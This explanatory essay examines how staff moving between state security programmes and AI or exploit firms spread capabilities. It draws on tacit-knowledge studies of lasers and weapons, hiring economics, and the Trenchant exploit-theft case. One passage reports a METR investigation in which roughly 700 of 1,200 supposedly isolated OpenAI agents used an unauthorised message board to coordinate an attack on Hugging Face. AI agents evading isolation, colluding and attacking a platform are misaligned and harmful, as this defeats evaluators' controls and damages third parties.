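# How staff moving between state security programmes and AI firms spread capabilities

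## What moves when people move between the security services and AI firms?

State security programmes, meaning military and intelligence programmes and the contractors who work for them, train people in skills that private companies also want, such as finding flaws in software, sorting huge volumes of intercepted data, and building machines that act without a human at the controls. Many of these people later found or join companies that make AI or security products. Others move from technology companies into work for the armed forces. These moves matter for security because some of the skills and tools can do serious damage, and the governments that paid for them meant to control who had them.

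A hypothetical engineer spends six years at a signals-intelligence agency, which gathers intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into computers. Her job is to find flaws in phone software and write code that uses them. She then resigns and joins a thirty-person start-up that trains AI models to find such flaws automatically. What does she take with her from the agency?

### What she could take

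Her old agency's security officers would worry first about files. She could leave with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The most prized kind, a zero-day exploit, uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so nothing blocks it until someone writes a fix (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021, *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities*). The code can stay useful for months after the maker finds out. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) puts the average wait for a patch to industrial control software at 150 days, and the plants that run the software then need time to install it.

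An exploit on a memory stick is codified knowledge, meaning knowledge held in documents, code or data that other people can copy and use without its author. An AI firm's codified knowledge includes the weights of its models. Weights are a very large set of numbers, adjusted bit by bit in training, that store what a model has learned from data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an open-weight model. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, mostly keep theirs secret. They therefore worry about their weights much as the agency worries about its exploits.

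Even if the engineer is honest and takes no files, she takes tacit knowledge, which is know-how that comes from practice. She can still look at unfamiliar phone software and guess where the flaw will be, and she knows which approaches will waste a month. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) borrows Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so that documents and computer files cannot fully pass it on.

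Carrigan's example comes from Iran's programme to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves because technicians had assembled them with bare hands. A single drop of sweat is more than enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute, so the remedy was fabric gloves. The example is slightly awkward, because an instruction to wear gloves is easy to write down once somebody knows it is needed. But much tacit knowledge probably consists of details like this, which experienced people never thought to write down.

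The line between the two sorts of knowledge also shifts over time. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a laboratory method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later the skill was built into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Similarly, if the models at the engineer's start-up learn to find flaws the way she does, their weights will contain part of her judgement, and a thief could then take it without hiring her.

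When an engineer moves between a security service and an AI firm, her know-how spreads more slowly than an exploit, which can be copied to any number of people overnight. Colleagues pick up know-how by working beside someone who has it, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) treats the expert's time as the bottleneck. In its economic model, only the more skilled experts take on novices, several at a time, and some of those novices later train others. The engineer might therefore train a handful of colleagues in her first years, and they might train more.

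She also has contacts and access. She knows which former colleagues are good, which are restless, and which official decides what the agency buys. Her access is whatever she can still use, such as an account nobody closed or a friend who will answer a question he should refuse. Contacts and access can't replace the skill of finding flaws in a phone, but they can help a firm recruit people who have it. DeSombre and colleagues describe a market in which researchers first sell flaws to a company and may later join its staff.

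People who change jobs also bring norms, their sense of what is acceptable. Smeets describes lawyers working throughout American military hacking operations. In Operation Glowing Symphony, a 2016 effort to disrupt the Islamic State group's use of the internet, legal experts helped write the mission checklist and the authorisation procedure. Someone who trained under rules like these may expect a legal sign-off before anyone breaks into a phone, and may object when a new employer has no such step. They may equally have come to see breaking into phones as routine. It is unclear which habit survives a change of employer.

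Egloff and Shires (2021), in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and State Violence*, define an offensive cyber capability as a combination of people, technologies and organisational attributes. By that definition, an engineer who changes employers takes only part of the capability with her. Smeets's inventory of a working cyber force also includes linguists, analysts who know the target country, databases that map target networks, and simulated networks for testing tools before use. A start-up without these can use only some of what she knows. An organisation's ability to use a newcomer's knowledge is usually called its absorptive capacity, and it differs greatly between a thirty-person company and a rich state with its own hacking unit.

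### Routes and destinations

The simplest route is to resign and start work elsewhere, which ends the formal tie to the old employer. Founding a company is a bigger step, because founders tend to recruit former colleagues. A team that already works well together may then move as a unit, with habits and a division of labour that no single member could bring alone.

Contractor work makes it harder to say when someone has moved. When a company takes over a task from an agency, the same people can end up doing the same job for a different employer. Contractors can also work for a foreign state. DeSombre and colleagues cite Project Raven, in which former intelligence staff, most of them American, worked for the United Arab Emirates through contractors.

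Other arrangements keep people tied to both the state and a firm. On secondment, an employer lends someone out for a fixed time. A reservist keeps a civilian job and serves part-time in the armed forces. A retired general on a company's advisory board may give it a few days a year. People on such terms go back and forth, so knowledge can flow in both directions for years. Advice can also matter a great deal. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism coordinator, recommended that the Emirates set up a cyber surveillance agency. According to DeSombre and colleagues, Clarke's consulting firm then designed the agency's structure and hired American subcontractors to build its covert networks and provide training.

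Covert placement is different because an intelligence service puts its own person inside a company, or recruits someone already there, without the company's knowledge. The service wants the company's secrets, which at a frontier AI lab could mean a model's weights or the unpublished methods behind them.

All four of these things can also move from companies to states. A lab researcher who serves as a reservist brings the army hands-on experience of training and testing large models, contacts, and perhaps the lab's views on which uses of AI are unacceptable.

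Where a person goes matters at least as much as how she gets there. At a domestic firm, she stays under the laws of the state that trained her, which may well be the firm's main customer. A firm in an allied country is subject to another government, with its own export rules and list of acceptable buyers. Other firms will serve any government that can pay. DeSombre and colleagues use the term "Access-as-a-Service" for companies that sell ready-made intrusion, often to governments that cannot develop it themselves; those that sell tools for secretly reading phones or computers are spyware vendors. An engineer at such a firm can, in effect, work for many states at once. A person may also go to work for a rival state, either directly or through a company it controls.

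These destinations overlap. A domestic start-up can take on a foreign customer or sell itself to a foreign owner, and the engineer's work then goes to people she never chose to work for.

### When a move counts as proliferation

The term "proliferation" came into this field from nuclear arms control. The Pall Mall Process (2025), a diplomatic initiative led by Britain and France, now provides an agreed definition for hacking tools in its *Code of Practice for States*. The code defines proliferation as "the uncontrolled dissemination" of commercial cyber intrusion capabilities to states and others, in a manner that "significantly increases the breadth of access" to them and the potential for "irresponsible use". Use is irresponsible if it threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace and either lacks proper safeguards and oversight or conflicts with international law. The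 code is voluntary, and more than 27 countries have supported it, according to the UK government. Companion guidelines for companies, also voluntary, followed in November 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the United States signed on to them.

The definition requires that access widen significantly, that nobody control the spread, and that the result be more opportunity for abuse. The engineer's new job meets none of these conditions if her start-up sells its flaw-finder to software makers who want to repair their own products. Defenders need the same skill as attackers, since both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, and the code acknowledges that many intrusion tools have legitimate purposes. But the code does treat job changes as a possible channel, since it asks governments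 to reduce the risk that officials will misuse offensive skills after they leave.

The code covers only commercial intrusion tools and services, which excludes model weights and the know-how behind a military AI system. Under a broader definition based on the same idea, proliferation is the spread of a capability beyond the actors who controlled it, in a way that raises the risk of harmful use.

History gives some reason not to treat every departure as a leak. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and its allies feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills to states seeking nuclear weapons, so they paid for programmes to keep those scientists in peaceful work. Carrigan writes that these programmes made slow progress, yet there was no mass exodus to such states, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all building nuclear programmes. Many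 of the scientists emigrated to the West instead.

Carrigan found that states that succeeded in building a bomb almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often under the label of civilian energy, and then brought them home. As late as 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while Western governments were watching for Russians leaving the country. Training that looked like ordinary study and work experience therefore spread much more expertise than the emigration that alarmed governments, which spread very little. The parallel with software is loose, because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium and an industry to make it. DeSombre and colleagues argue that the barrier to entry in hacking rises gradually, and one skilled person may get further there than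 in building a bomb.

We can judge any move better by asking who gained a capability they would otherwise have lacked, and how much sooner they got it, than by counting departures, which settles little.

AI safety researchers study a similar question about AI models through uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with a model's help and how well they do it with, say, only an internet connection. The difference is the model's contribution. For a person who changes jobs, the baseline is whatever the new employer would have done without her: hired someone else, bought a tool, or learned by trial and error. The Iranian engineers worked out the problem with the gloves by themselves through trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and, by Carrigan's estimate, probably weeks of work. A veteran in the workshop would have saved them those weeks. More generally, Dennis expects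 that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably not stop, but will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The test therefore covers how much sooner someone gains a capability, as well as who gains it.

How much capability an engineer spreads depends heavily on where she goes. If she joins a domestic firm whose main customer is her old agency, hardly anyone gains a capability they lacked. A rival state with a large hacking programme might save a few months of work. It might also learn how her old agency works, which would hurt the agency badly without spreading much capability. A small state with no programme may not be able to use her skills at all. The biggest gain probably goes to a buyer with money and a competent team but no experience, or to a vendor that serves many such buyers.

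What an employer could do without the recruit also changes over time. The Pall Mall code predicts that AI will make intrusion tools more widely available, and a veteran adds less if a government can get from a public model the help it once needed a veteran for. Nobody can observe what an employer would have done without a particular recruit, but an investigator can often find out what the employer could do before she arrived, what it could do a year later, and whether anyone was selling the same thing at the time.

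## How much of a capability is in people's heads?

An honest engineer who leaves a signals-intelligence agency takes no files, so what she can spread depends on how much of the agency's capability nobody has written down. Sociologists have studied this kind of unwritten knowledge since the 1970s, first in the case of a laser and later in nuclear and biological weapons. Economists have measured what firms gain when they hire each other's staff. Very little of this research concerns hacking, and some of it applies poorly to that field.

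### Lasers, bombs and germs

In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory got a new kind of gas laser to work, and the design stayed secret for two years. The TEA laser, as it became known, needed only £500 to £2,000 of equipment, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people there and then at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique on.

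Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several groups had tried and there was plenty to read. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working one. Years later, Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* about one detail the articles left out. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so it had too much inductance (opposition to a rapid change in current) and the laser didn't work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

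The technique spread only partly through job changes. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of knowledge between laboratories, and four of them involved somebody moving for a long period. The rest happened through visits and telephone calls, so a ban on changing employers would not have stopped most of them.

The articles also lacked some information that was not tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that it published enough to prove the thing worked but never enough for others to repeat it. Scientists could write down a detail they withhold like this, or give it away in one careless phone call, whereas a skill takes months of practice to learn. Studies of tacit knowledge tend to count both withheld details and skills as know-how missing from papers.

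Experienced people can pass on mistakes as well. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory could not achieve that precision. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

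MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the same holds for nuclear weapons, although a weapons programme is a much larger undertaking than building a laser. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft. Their evidence includes interviews with American designers and the history of each country's programme, and it also appears in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

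The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos thought the design work would be easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. The first staffing plan allowed for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because the engineering turned out to be much harder than the physics.

Forty years on, the nuclear weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had some of the world's fastest computers to simulate explosions, but they still relied on judgement to decide which parts of the simulations to believe. They said a newcomer with a relevant physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook and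 gave up.

The most useful comparison for personnel flow is between the Soviet and British bombs, because both countries set out to copy the same American design. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, but nobody from the American project joined the Soviet one. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they wrote a manual from memory. The Soviet copy took four years from the arrival of the documents, while the British one took five, longer than the American original.

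If most of the capability had been in people's heads, Britain should have been much quicker to build a bomb. MacKenzie gives some reasons why it wasn't. Stalin gave his scientists enormous priority, while other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, which had little to do with bomb design. But the British veterans also had gaps in their knowledge. Each had worked on only one part of the project, their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was sketchy, and none of them knew how to make the crucibles for melting it. Even with twenty experienced recruits, including some of the best in the world, Britain had to repeat most of the work, and by early 1952 the weapons work alone employed more than a thousand people.

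In some cases, one recruit did seem to matter. Dennis describes early builders of cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles in a spiral, who often failed unless they had one of the inventor's own students with them. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a graduate of the inventor's laboratory to make sure his project succeeded. Dennis also cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about specialised detonators, an exception to the pattern Carrigan found of states training their own people. Cyclotrons and detonators are single machines or components, whereas a bomb programme needs hundreds of people who know different things, and one newcomer knows little of what they know together.

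Work on biological weapons supports this. In her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the way people share knowledge limits such programmes, and that secrecy makes sharing harder by restricting who may talk to whom. Her 2014 book of the same title, reviewed by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, covers the American and Soviet programmes and the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former participants, mainly from the two large programmes. When either superpower moved work from one site to another, it met long delays and repeated failures. Aum Shinrikyo likewise lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

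These moves are a hard test because the work suffered even though the organisation, the purpose and many of the documents stayed the same. A change of employer disrupts far more. Her point about secrecy also applies to states that recruit foreigners covertly, since a recruit whom security staff keep apart from everyone else will teach very few people.

### Newcomers who rebuilt it

The Soviet Union, France and China still got the bomb with little personal contact with anyone who had designed one, and their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie concedes that this counts against any strong version of the thesis. The Soviet biological programme was inefficient, but Eden and colleagues point out that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. In Collins's own study, two other laboratories, one British and one French, were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more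 advanced type of laser.

The time it takes to rebuild a capability is also hard to attribute to a lack of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals that Western laboratories first repeated in 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing know-how. But the Russian and Western scientists also distrusted each other, and *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on the same episode, called the importance of tacit knowledge "moot".

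The designers' testimony should also be discounted somewhat. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing in the 1990s, and they could argue against it by saying that their skills came from experience and needed constant practice. MacKenzie raises this objection himself and replies that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. That is a fair reply, but it only partly answers the objection. Nearly all the interviewees had also worked on advanced weapons, where small errors ruin the result, and a crude design may tolerate more error.

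He gives three more reasons not to overstate the case. People who know that a task is possible will persist through early failures. They may find the skills they need in a related field, as South Africa's engineers did in civilian nuclear power. They may also aim for something simpler than the original. All three reasons apply more strongly to software. Everyone knows that it is possible to break into phones and train large models, and thousands of people learn most of the necessary skills in ordinary security firms and universities.

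The history therefore fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. But it doesn't provide a figure for the delay, which depends on how much the newcomers already know, how much money they have and how cheaply they can practise.

### What firms gain by hiring

Economists have put numbers on something different, which they call "learning by hiring": what a firm gains from a recruit beyond the recruit's own labour. The classic studies followed engineers and inventors as they changed employers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as finding that engineers who move carry know-how between companies, and that the amount depends on the circumstances of the move. Later, Tambe and Hitt (2014) estimated that a firm hiring experienced IT staff from companies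 that invest heavily in IT gains the equivalent of 20–30% of the return those companies get on their own investment.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied the method to AI. From about 460 million American job records covering 2010 to 2023, they identified 1.2 million people whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI skills and followed them from firm to firm. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the firms it hired from, weighted by how many of its AI recruits came from each. A company that takes half its AI recruits from a firm where 2% of staff do AI work, and half from one where 0.4% do, has an AI pool of 1.2%.

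They then found that companies with a larger pool sold slightly more, given the same materials, capital, AI staff and other staff. The pool's estimated contribution to output was about 0.5%, which in their model means that doubling the pool goes with roughly a third of one per cent more sales. Comparable estimates for IT staff are 2–3%, but IT workers make up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers about 0.2%, so the AI effect is larger relative to the number of people involved.

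Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because better-run companies can attract people from better places. Wang and colleagues tried to address this using differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-competes, contract terms that bar people from joining rivals. They found effects in the same direction and sensibly drew no conclusion from their size.

Their more surprising result is that the gain came almost entirely from recruits whose old employers had flat structures or ran many quick experiments. Recruits from other firms produced little or no measurable gain. They suggest that staff in flat or experimental firms see a whole project, from data to customer, and so learn things that are useful elsewhere. This may be right, but the measure of flatness is weak. It divides a firm's headcount by its number of management levels, counted from a list of twelve, so a company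 with 100,000 employees will score as flat however hierarchical it is. If the explanation holds, an engineer from an agency that tells people only what they need to know may bring less to a new employer than her years of service suggest.

Li and colleagues used some 535 million employment records to map AI workers' moves between listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of recruiting firms took 73% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. The researchers scored each firm's position in this network with PageRank, which gives a high score to firms that attract people from other high-scoring firms. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with about 2.3% higher company value the following year, with the number of AI staff held constant. The link with earnings was weaker.

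A firm with bright prospects attracts both investors and good recruits, so the 2.3% could arise without any transfer of knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that financial results do not directly measure such transfer. Neither study measures dangerous capabilities. A vendor could learn to break into a new model of phone and show no change in sales for a year, while a retailer could gain a great deal from an AI team whose work poses no threat. Li and colleagues also leave out moves involving government agencies or unlisted start-ups and moves between their three regions, which matter most for proliferation. The economic research gives good reason to believe that recruits carry useful knowledge and that the amount varies greatly with where they worked, but it does not provide a rate at which a spy agency's skills spread.

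### Which parts of AI and hacking are written down

Tacit knowledge probably protects software less well than the nuclear cases suggest. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but the country still had to build an industry to make one. Stolen model weights are the finished product, and running them takes very little of the skill that went into training the model. A stolen exploit is also ready to use until somebody patches the flaw. The thief still lacks the ability to make the next model or exploit, which soon matters more in fields that move this fast.

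At a frontier AI lab, the codified part includes the weights, the training code, the data and many internal papers. The tacit part is mostly knowing how to run the work. A large training run keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks or months, and when the results look strange, somebody has to decide whether the hardware is faulty, the data is bad or nothing is wrong. Researchers also test ideas on small models first and must guess which results will hold for a big one, much as bomb designers must sense which simulations to trust. Nuclear tests and frontier training runs are both so expensive that few people get to practise on them. A lab that hires someone who has worked on a frontier run gets experience it could otherwise get only from a failed run.

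Hacking is closer to the laser. Exploits, malware and maps of target networks are written down, but the skill of finding flaws is largely tacit. A beginner can practise it by attacking a copy of the software on her own computer as often as she likes. A determined newcomer can therefore learn this skill without a veteran more easily than she could learn to run a frontier training job.

Organising an operation is harder to practise. A mistake against a real target can alert it and expose the tools, and the work depends on people with quite different skills. Smeets lists what a cyber force needs besides hackers, which helps explain why states struggle to build one even when they can buy exploits. A lone recruit can describe how to make such a mix of people work together but can't reproduce it, because that knowledge belongs to the group.

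People also carry unpublished facts that are easy to state and spread almost as easily as files. After 1945 the world knew that both uranium and plutonium bombs worked, and MacKenzie notes that this let the Soviet programme concentrate on one at first, whereas the Americans had pursued both. Similarly, a researcher who leaves an AI lab knows which of its ideas failed and which one produced the last big improvement. She can tell her new colleagues this in a minute, without an apprenticeship, and it may save them months of experiments.

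### Do AI models make the person matter less?

Iraq bought computers, relevant software and precision equipment for its nuclear programme before 1991, but still lacked enough skilled people to finish a design. People have repeatedly expected machines to replace skill in weapons work, and Ouagrham-Gormley expected AI to disappoint them again. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, she argued that new tools, including AI, do not remove the expertise barrier in biology because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. She was speaking in January 2024, when models could do much less than they can now, and about living organisms, which are harder to control than code.

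The better reason to expect a change is that AI can absorb know-how from the people who use it. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) describes how an expert corrects a model's draft or approves an agent's steps, and the developer trains the next model on that feedback, so a judgement that nobody had written down becomes part of the weights. Catrinescu has not measured how quickly this happens, and treats the speed as the least certain part of a theoretical model.

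American payroll data, which Catrinescu takes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, provide some indirect evidence. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. Experienced people in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employment fell in jobs that rely on documented knowledge, but rose among experienced people whose knowledge comes from practice. Models seem to replace documented knowledge first. But these figures are about hiring, and the OECD thinks language models explain little of young people's difficulties.

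Catrinescu also collects studies comparing how much AI helps beginners and experienced workers. In one, customer-support agents became 14% more productive on average, and the least experienced became 34% more productive. In another, programmers produced 55% more code, but the increase was statistically significant only among juniors, and seniors used the tool less. On tasks like these, AI seems to give beginners part of what experience would have taught them. Both studies used older tools, and neither involved dangerous tasks.

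Agents can also organise. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security evaluation, but they communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack fell well short of a long covert campaign against a government, but the agents coordinated it without an experienced human operator.

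In AI research, an idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only sure test is an expensive training run. Even if a model proposes a thousand ideas, somebody still has to choose the few worth paying to test.

If that is right, someone who can judge AI experiments will stay valuable to a new employer longer than someone who finds flaws. An employer with a strong model and a competent engineer may already need the person who finds flaws less than it would have a few years ago.

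A government or spyware vendor that can't get the strongest AI models still needs skilled people and will pay for them. If it can get those models, a good recruit may become more valuable, because one experienced person directing many AI agents might do the work of a team. The models increase both what an employer can do without experienced recruits and what each recruit can add, and nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

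AI also affects how many people have know-how to take with them when they leave. Ide shows in an economic model that automating junior work can move beginners away from the best experts, which slows the spread of the best practices even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. The effect can reverse if the same technology lets each expert supervise more beginners. Experts may also lose skills. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish clinics in which doctors working without AI assistance found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before it came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. People who leave an agency or lab that relies heavily on AI may in time have less know-how to pass on.

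### A ten-person team

Suppose ten people at an agency find flaws in phones and write exploits for them. To use invented percentages, 40% of the team's capability is codified in its tools, notes and stock of exploits. The other 60% is tacit and evenly spread, so each member holds 6%. A company that hires one of them gets at most 6% of the team's capability, and a company that hires five gets at most 30%.

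The company will be able to use less than this, depending on its absorptive capacity. If it can use only half of what its recruits know, because it lacks target data or test equipment, the figures fall to 3% and 15%. On these numbers, a dishonest leaver who copies the whole archive takes 40% in files as well as the 6% in her head, which is more than seven honest colleagues take together.

Real teams seldom divide the tacit part so evenly. Suppose instead that one person holds half of it, which is 30% of the whole capability, and the other nine hold about 3.3% each.

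| Who leaves | Even spread | One key person |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary member | 6% | 3.3% |
| Five ordinary members | 30% | 16.7% |
| The key person alone | – | 30% |
| The key person and four others | – | 43.3% |

The key person now carries as much as five people did before. If people leave at random, the average loss per leaver is still 6%, so a security officer who counts departures would see no difference between the two teams. But the loss would be 30% if the key person left and less than 6% if any of the other nine did. If five people leave at random, there is a 50% chance that the key person is among them.

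Adding up shares like this assumes that each person's knowledge is useful by itself. When members know much the same things, the first recruit brings most of that knowledge and the fifth adds little. When their skills depend on one another, the first recruit may be nearly useless until the others arrive. The British bomb project was missing a skill that the others depended on, because it had more than twenty veterans but nobody who could make the crucibles.

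An outsider can rarely tell from ten similar CVs who the key person on a team is, but a former member can. The first thing an ordinary member gives a new employer may therefore be that person's name, which is worth far more to the employer than the member's own 3.3%.

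## What happened when state-trained hackers changed employers?

Two American criminal cases show in unusual detail what former intelligence staff did in later jobs. In one, the head of a hacking contractor copied his employer's exploits and sold them to a broker in Russia. In the other, a company in the United Arab Emirates openly hired former US intelligence and military staff to run hacking operations for the Emirati government. The defendants in both cases admitted the main facts, but their admissions follow the prosecutors' version and leave out whatever the governments wanted to keep secret.

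### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams worked at Australia's signals-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). The fullest account of his career is Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the security journalist Kim Zetter. In 2008 and 2009 his section vetted products such as firewalls and encryption devices for use on classified networks, and its staff could take them apart to look for flaws an enemy might use. The job was defensive, but Zetter points out that the agency's own hackers could have used the same flaws and that moving to offensive work would have been a natural step.

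By 2016 Williams had joined Linchpin Labs, a small exploit firm founded by intelligence veterans. In 2018 the American defence contractor L3Harris bought Linchpin and another Australian firm, Azimuth Security, and merged them into a subsidiary called Trenchant. Trenchant finds software flaws and sells exploits to the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

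In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account in the name of John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that buys and resells exploits. Operation Zero marketed them to customers outside NATO and to foreign intelligence agencies, The Record reported, and it advertised the Russian government as a client. Prosecutors said Williams chose it because it paid the most.

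He agreed to sell the first exploit for about $240,000. In December 2023 he signed a $2 million contract for another, in line with a price Operation Zero had advertised that September, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. By June 2025 he had sold eight components. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, of which he collected about $1.3 million. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period. His family and lawyer told the court about burnout, depression and money worries, while prosecutors pointed to his Porsche and the $718,000 he spent on holidays.

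Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection so that outsiders couldn't reach it. But Williams had a "super user" account that let him see everything on the network. He copied the code to a portable drive, removed anything that pointed to himself or the company, encrypted it and sent it to the broker.

In October 2024 the company made Williams general manager. That month the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code, and Trenchant opened an internal inquiry. Williams supervised the person who ran it. The inquiry found no break-in, but it did find that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer by video call, and the company later fired him on suspicion of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. The developer told the news site TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones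 and had no access to the Chrome exploits. Nobody has shown that Williams steered the inquiry towards the developer, but prosecutors said that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame.

The FBI was running its own investigation by then. Williams knew this when he sold the eighth component for $500,000 in June 2025. Days later he met with the agents and told them how an insider would most likely have taken the code. When they confronted him in August with his contracts and payment records, he confessed and said he had used the method he had described.

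Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years.

The department put the loss to his employer at $35 million, which Williams accepted. The figure seems to have come from Williams himself, who had told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The court later ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million, as Zero Day reported. Trenchant's evidence on its losses is under seal, so outsiders can't check either number. Both are estimates of lost business, which is a poor guide to the harm to anyone whose phone or computer the tools were used to break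 into. In the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the US attorney Jeanine Pirro said that foreign hackers had "likely" used the exploits against many victims, but prosecutors have not publicly identified any.

Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that Trenchant could have sold them to anyone without the government's permission, and that Williams had picked the ones he thought least harmful. The lawyer also said prosecutors could not show that Williams knew the Russian government would get them. That claim is hard to believe, because the buyer named the Russian government in its advertising. But if the lawyer is right that the tools were unclassified and could be sold to anyone, the law protected some of the most powerful hacking tools in private hands no more than any other valuable company secret.

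On the day Williams was sentenced, the US Treasury put sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies, including a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang that had attacked American hospitals with ransomware. The State Department separately sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the Emirates under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department had never used that law before. US officials said that Operation Zero had resold the exploits to at least one unauthorised user. Williams himself had discovered that a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he then sold at least one more tool.

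### What the support payments were for

The contracts covered support as well as delivery. Operation Zero generally paid a first sum once it had confirmed that an exploit worked, and promised more if the exploit kept working or if Williams updated it. In one contract, he agreed to provide at least three months of "follow-on support" at $10,000 a month. Exploits need support because any software update may stop them working, and a good seller can sometimes get round the change.

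The buyer apparently wanted help as well as files. A broker with enough skilled staff would have had little reason to pay a stranger for maintenance. Williams may have been well placed to provide it, since the court papers mention "code he wrote and sold", which suggests that he wrote some of the stolen code himself.

But three months of help cost only $30,000, an eighth of the $240,000 that Williams negotiated for his first exploit, which is the lowest publicly known price for a component. Delayed payment also protects a buyer from paying in full for an exploit that soon stops working. About $2.7 million of the promised $4 million was still unpaid when the FBI caught him, and some of that was more a guarantee of quality than a fee for teaching. Such terms seem normal in the trade. The Emirati company in the second case also got maintenance when it bought exploits from an American firm in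 2016.

Williams was also still at Trenchant. If a software update broke one of the stolen exploits, he could have tried to repair it himself, or waited for his staff to repair Trenchant's copy and then stolen the repaired version. The second kind of support would have required his access but very little skill. Neither prosecutors nor Williams has said publicly what support he gave.

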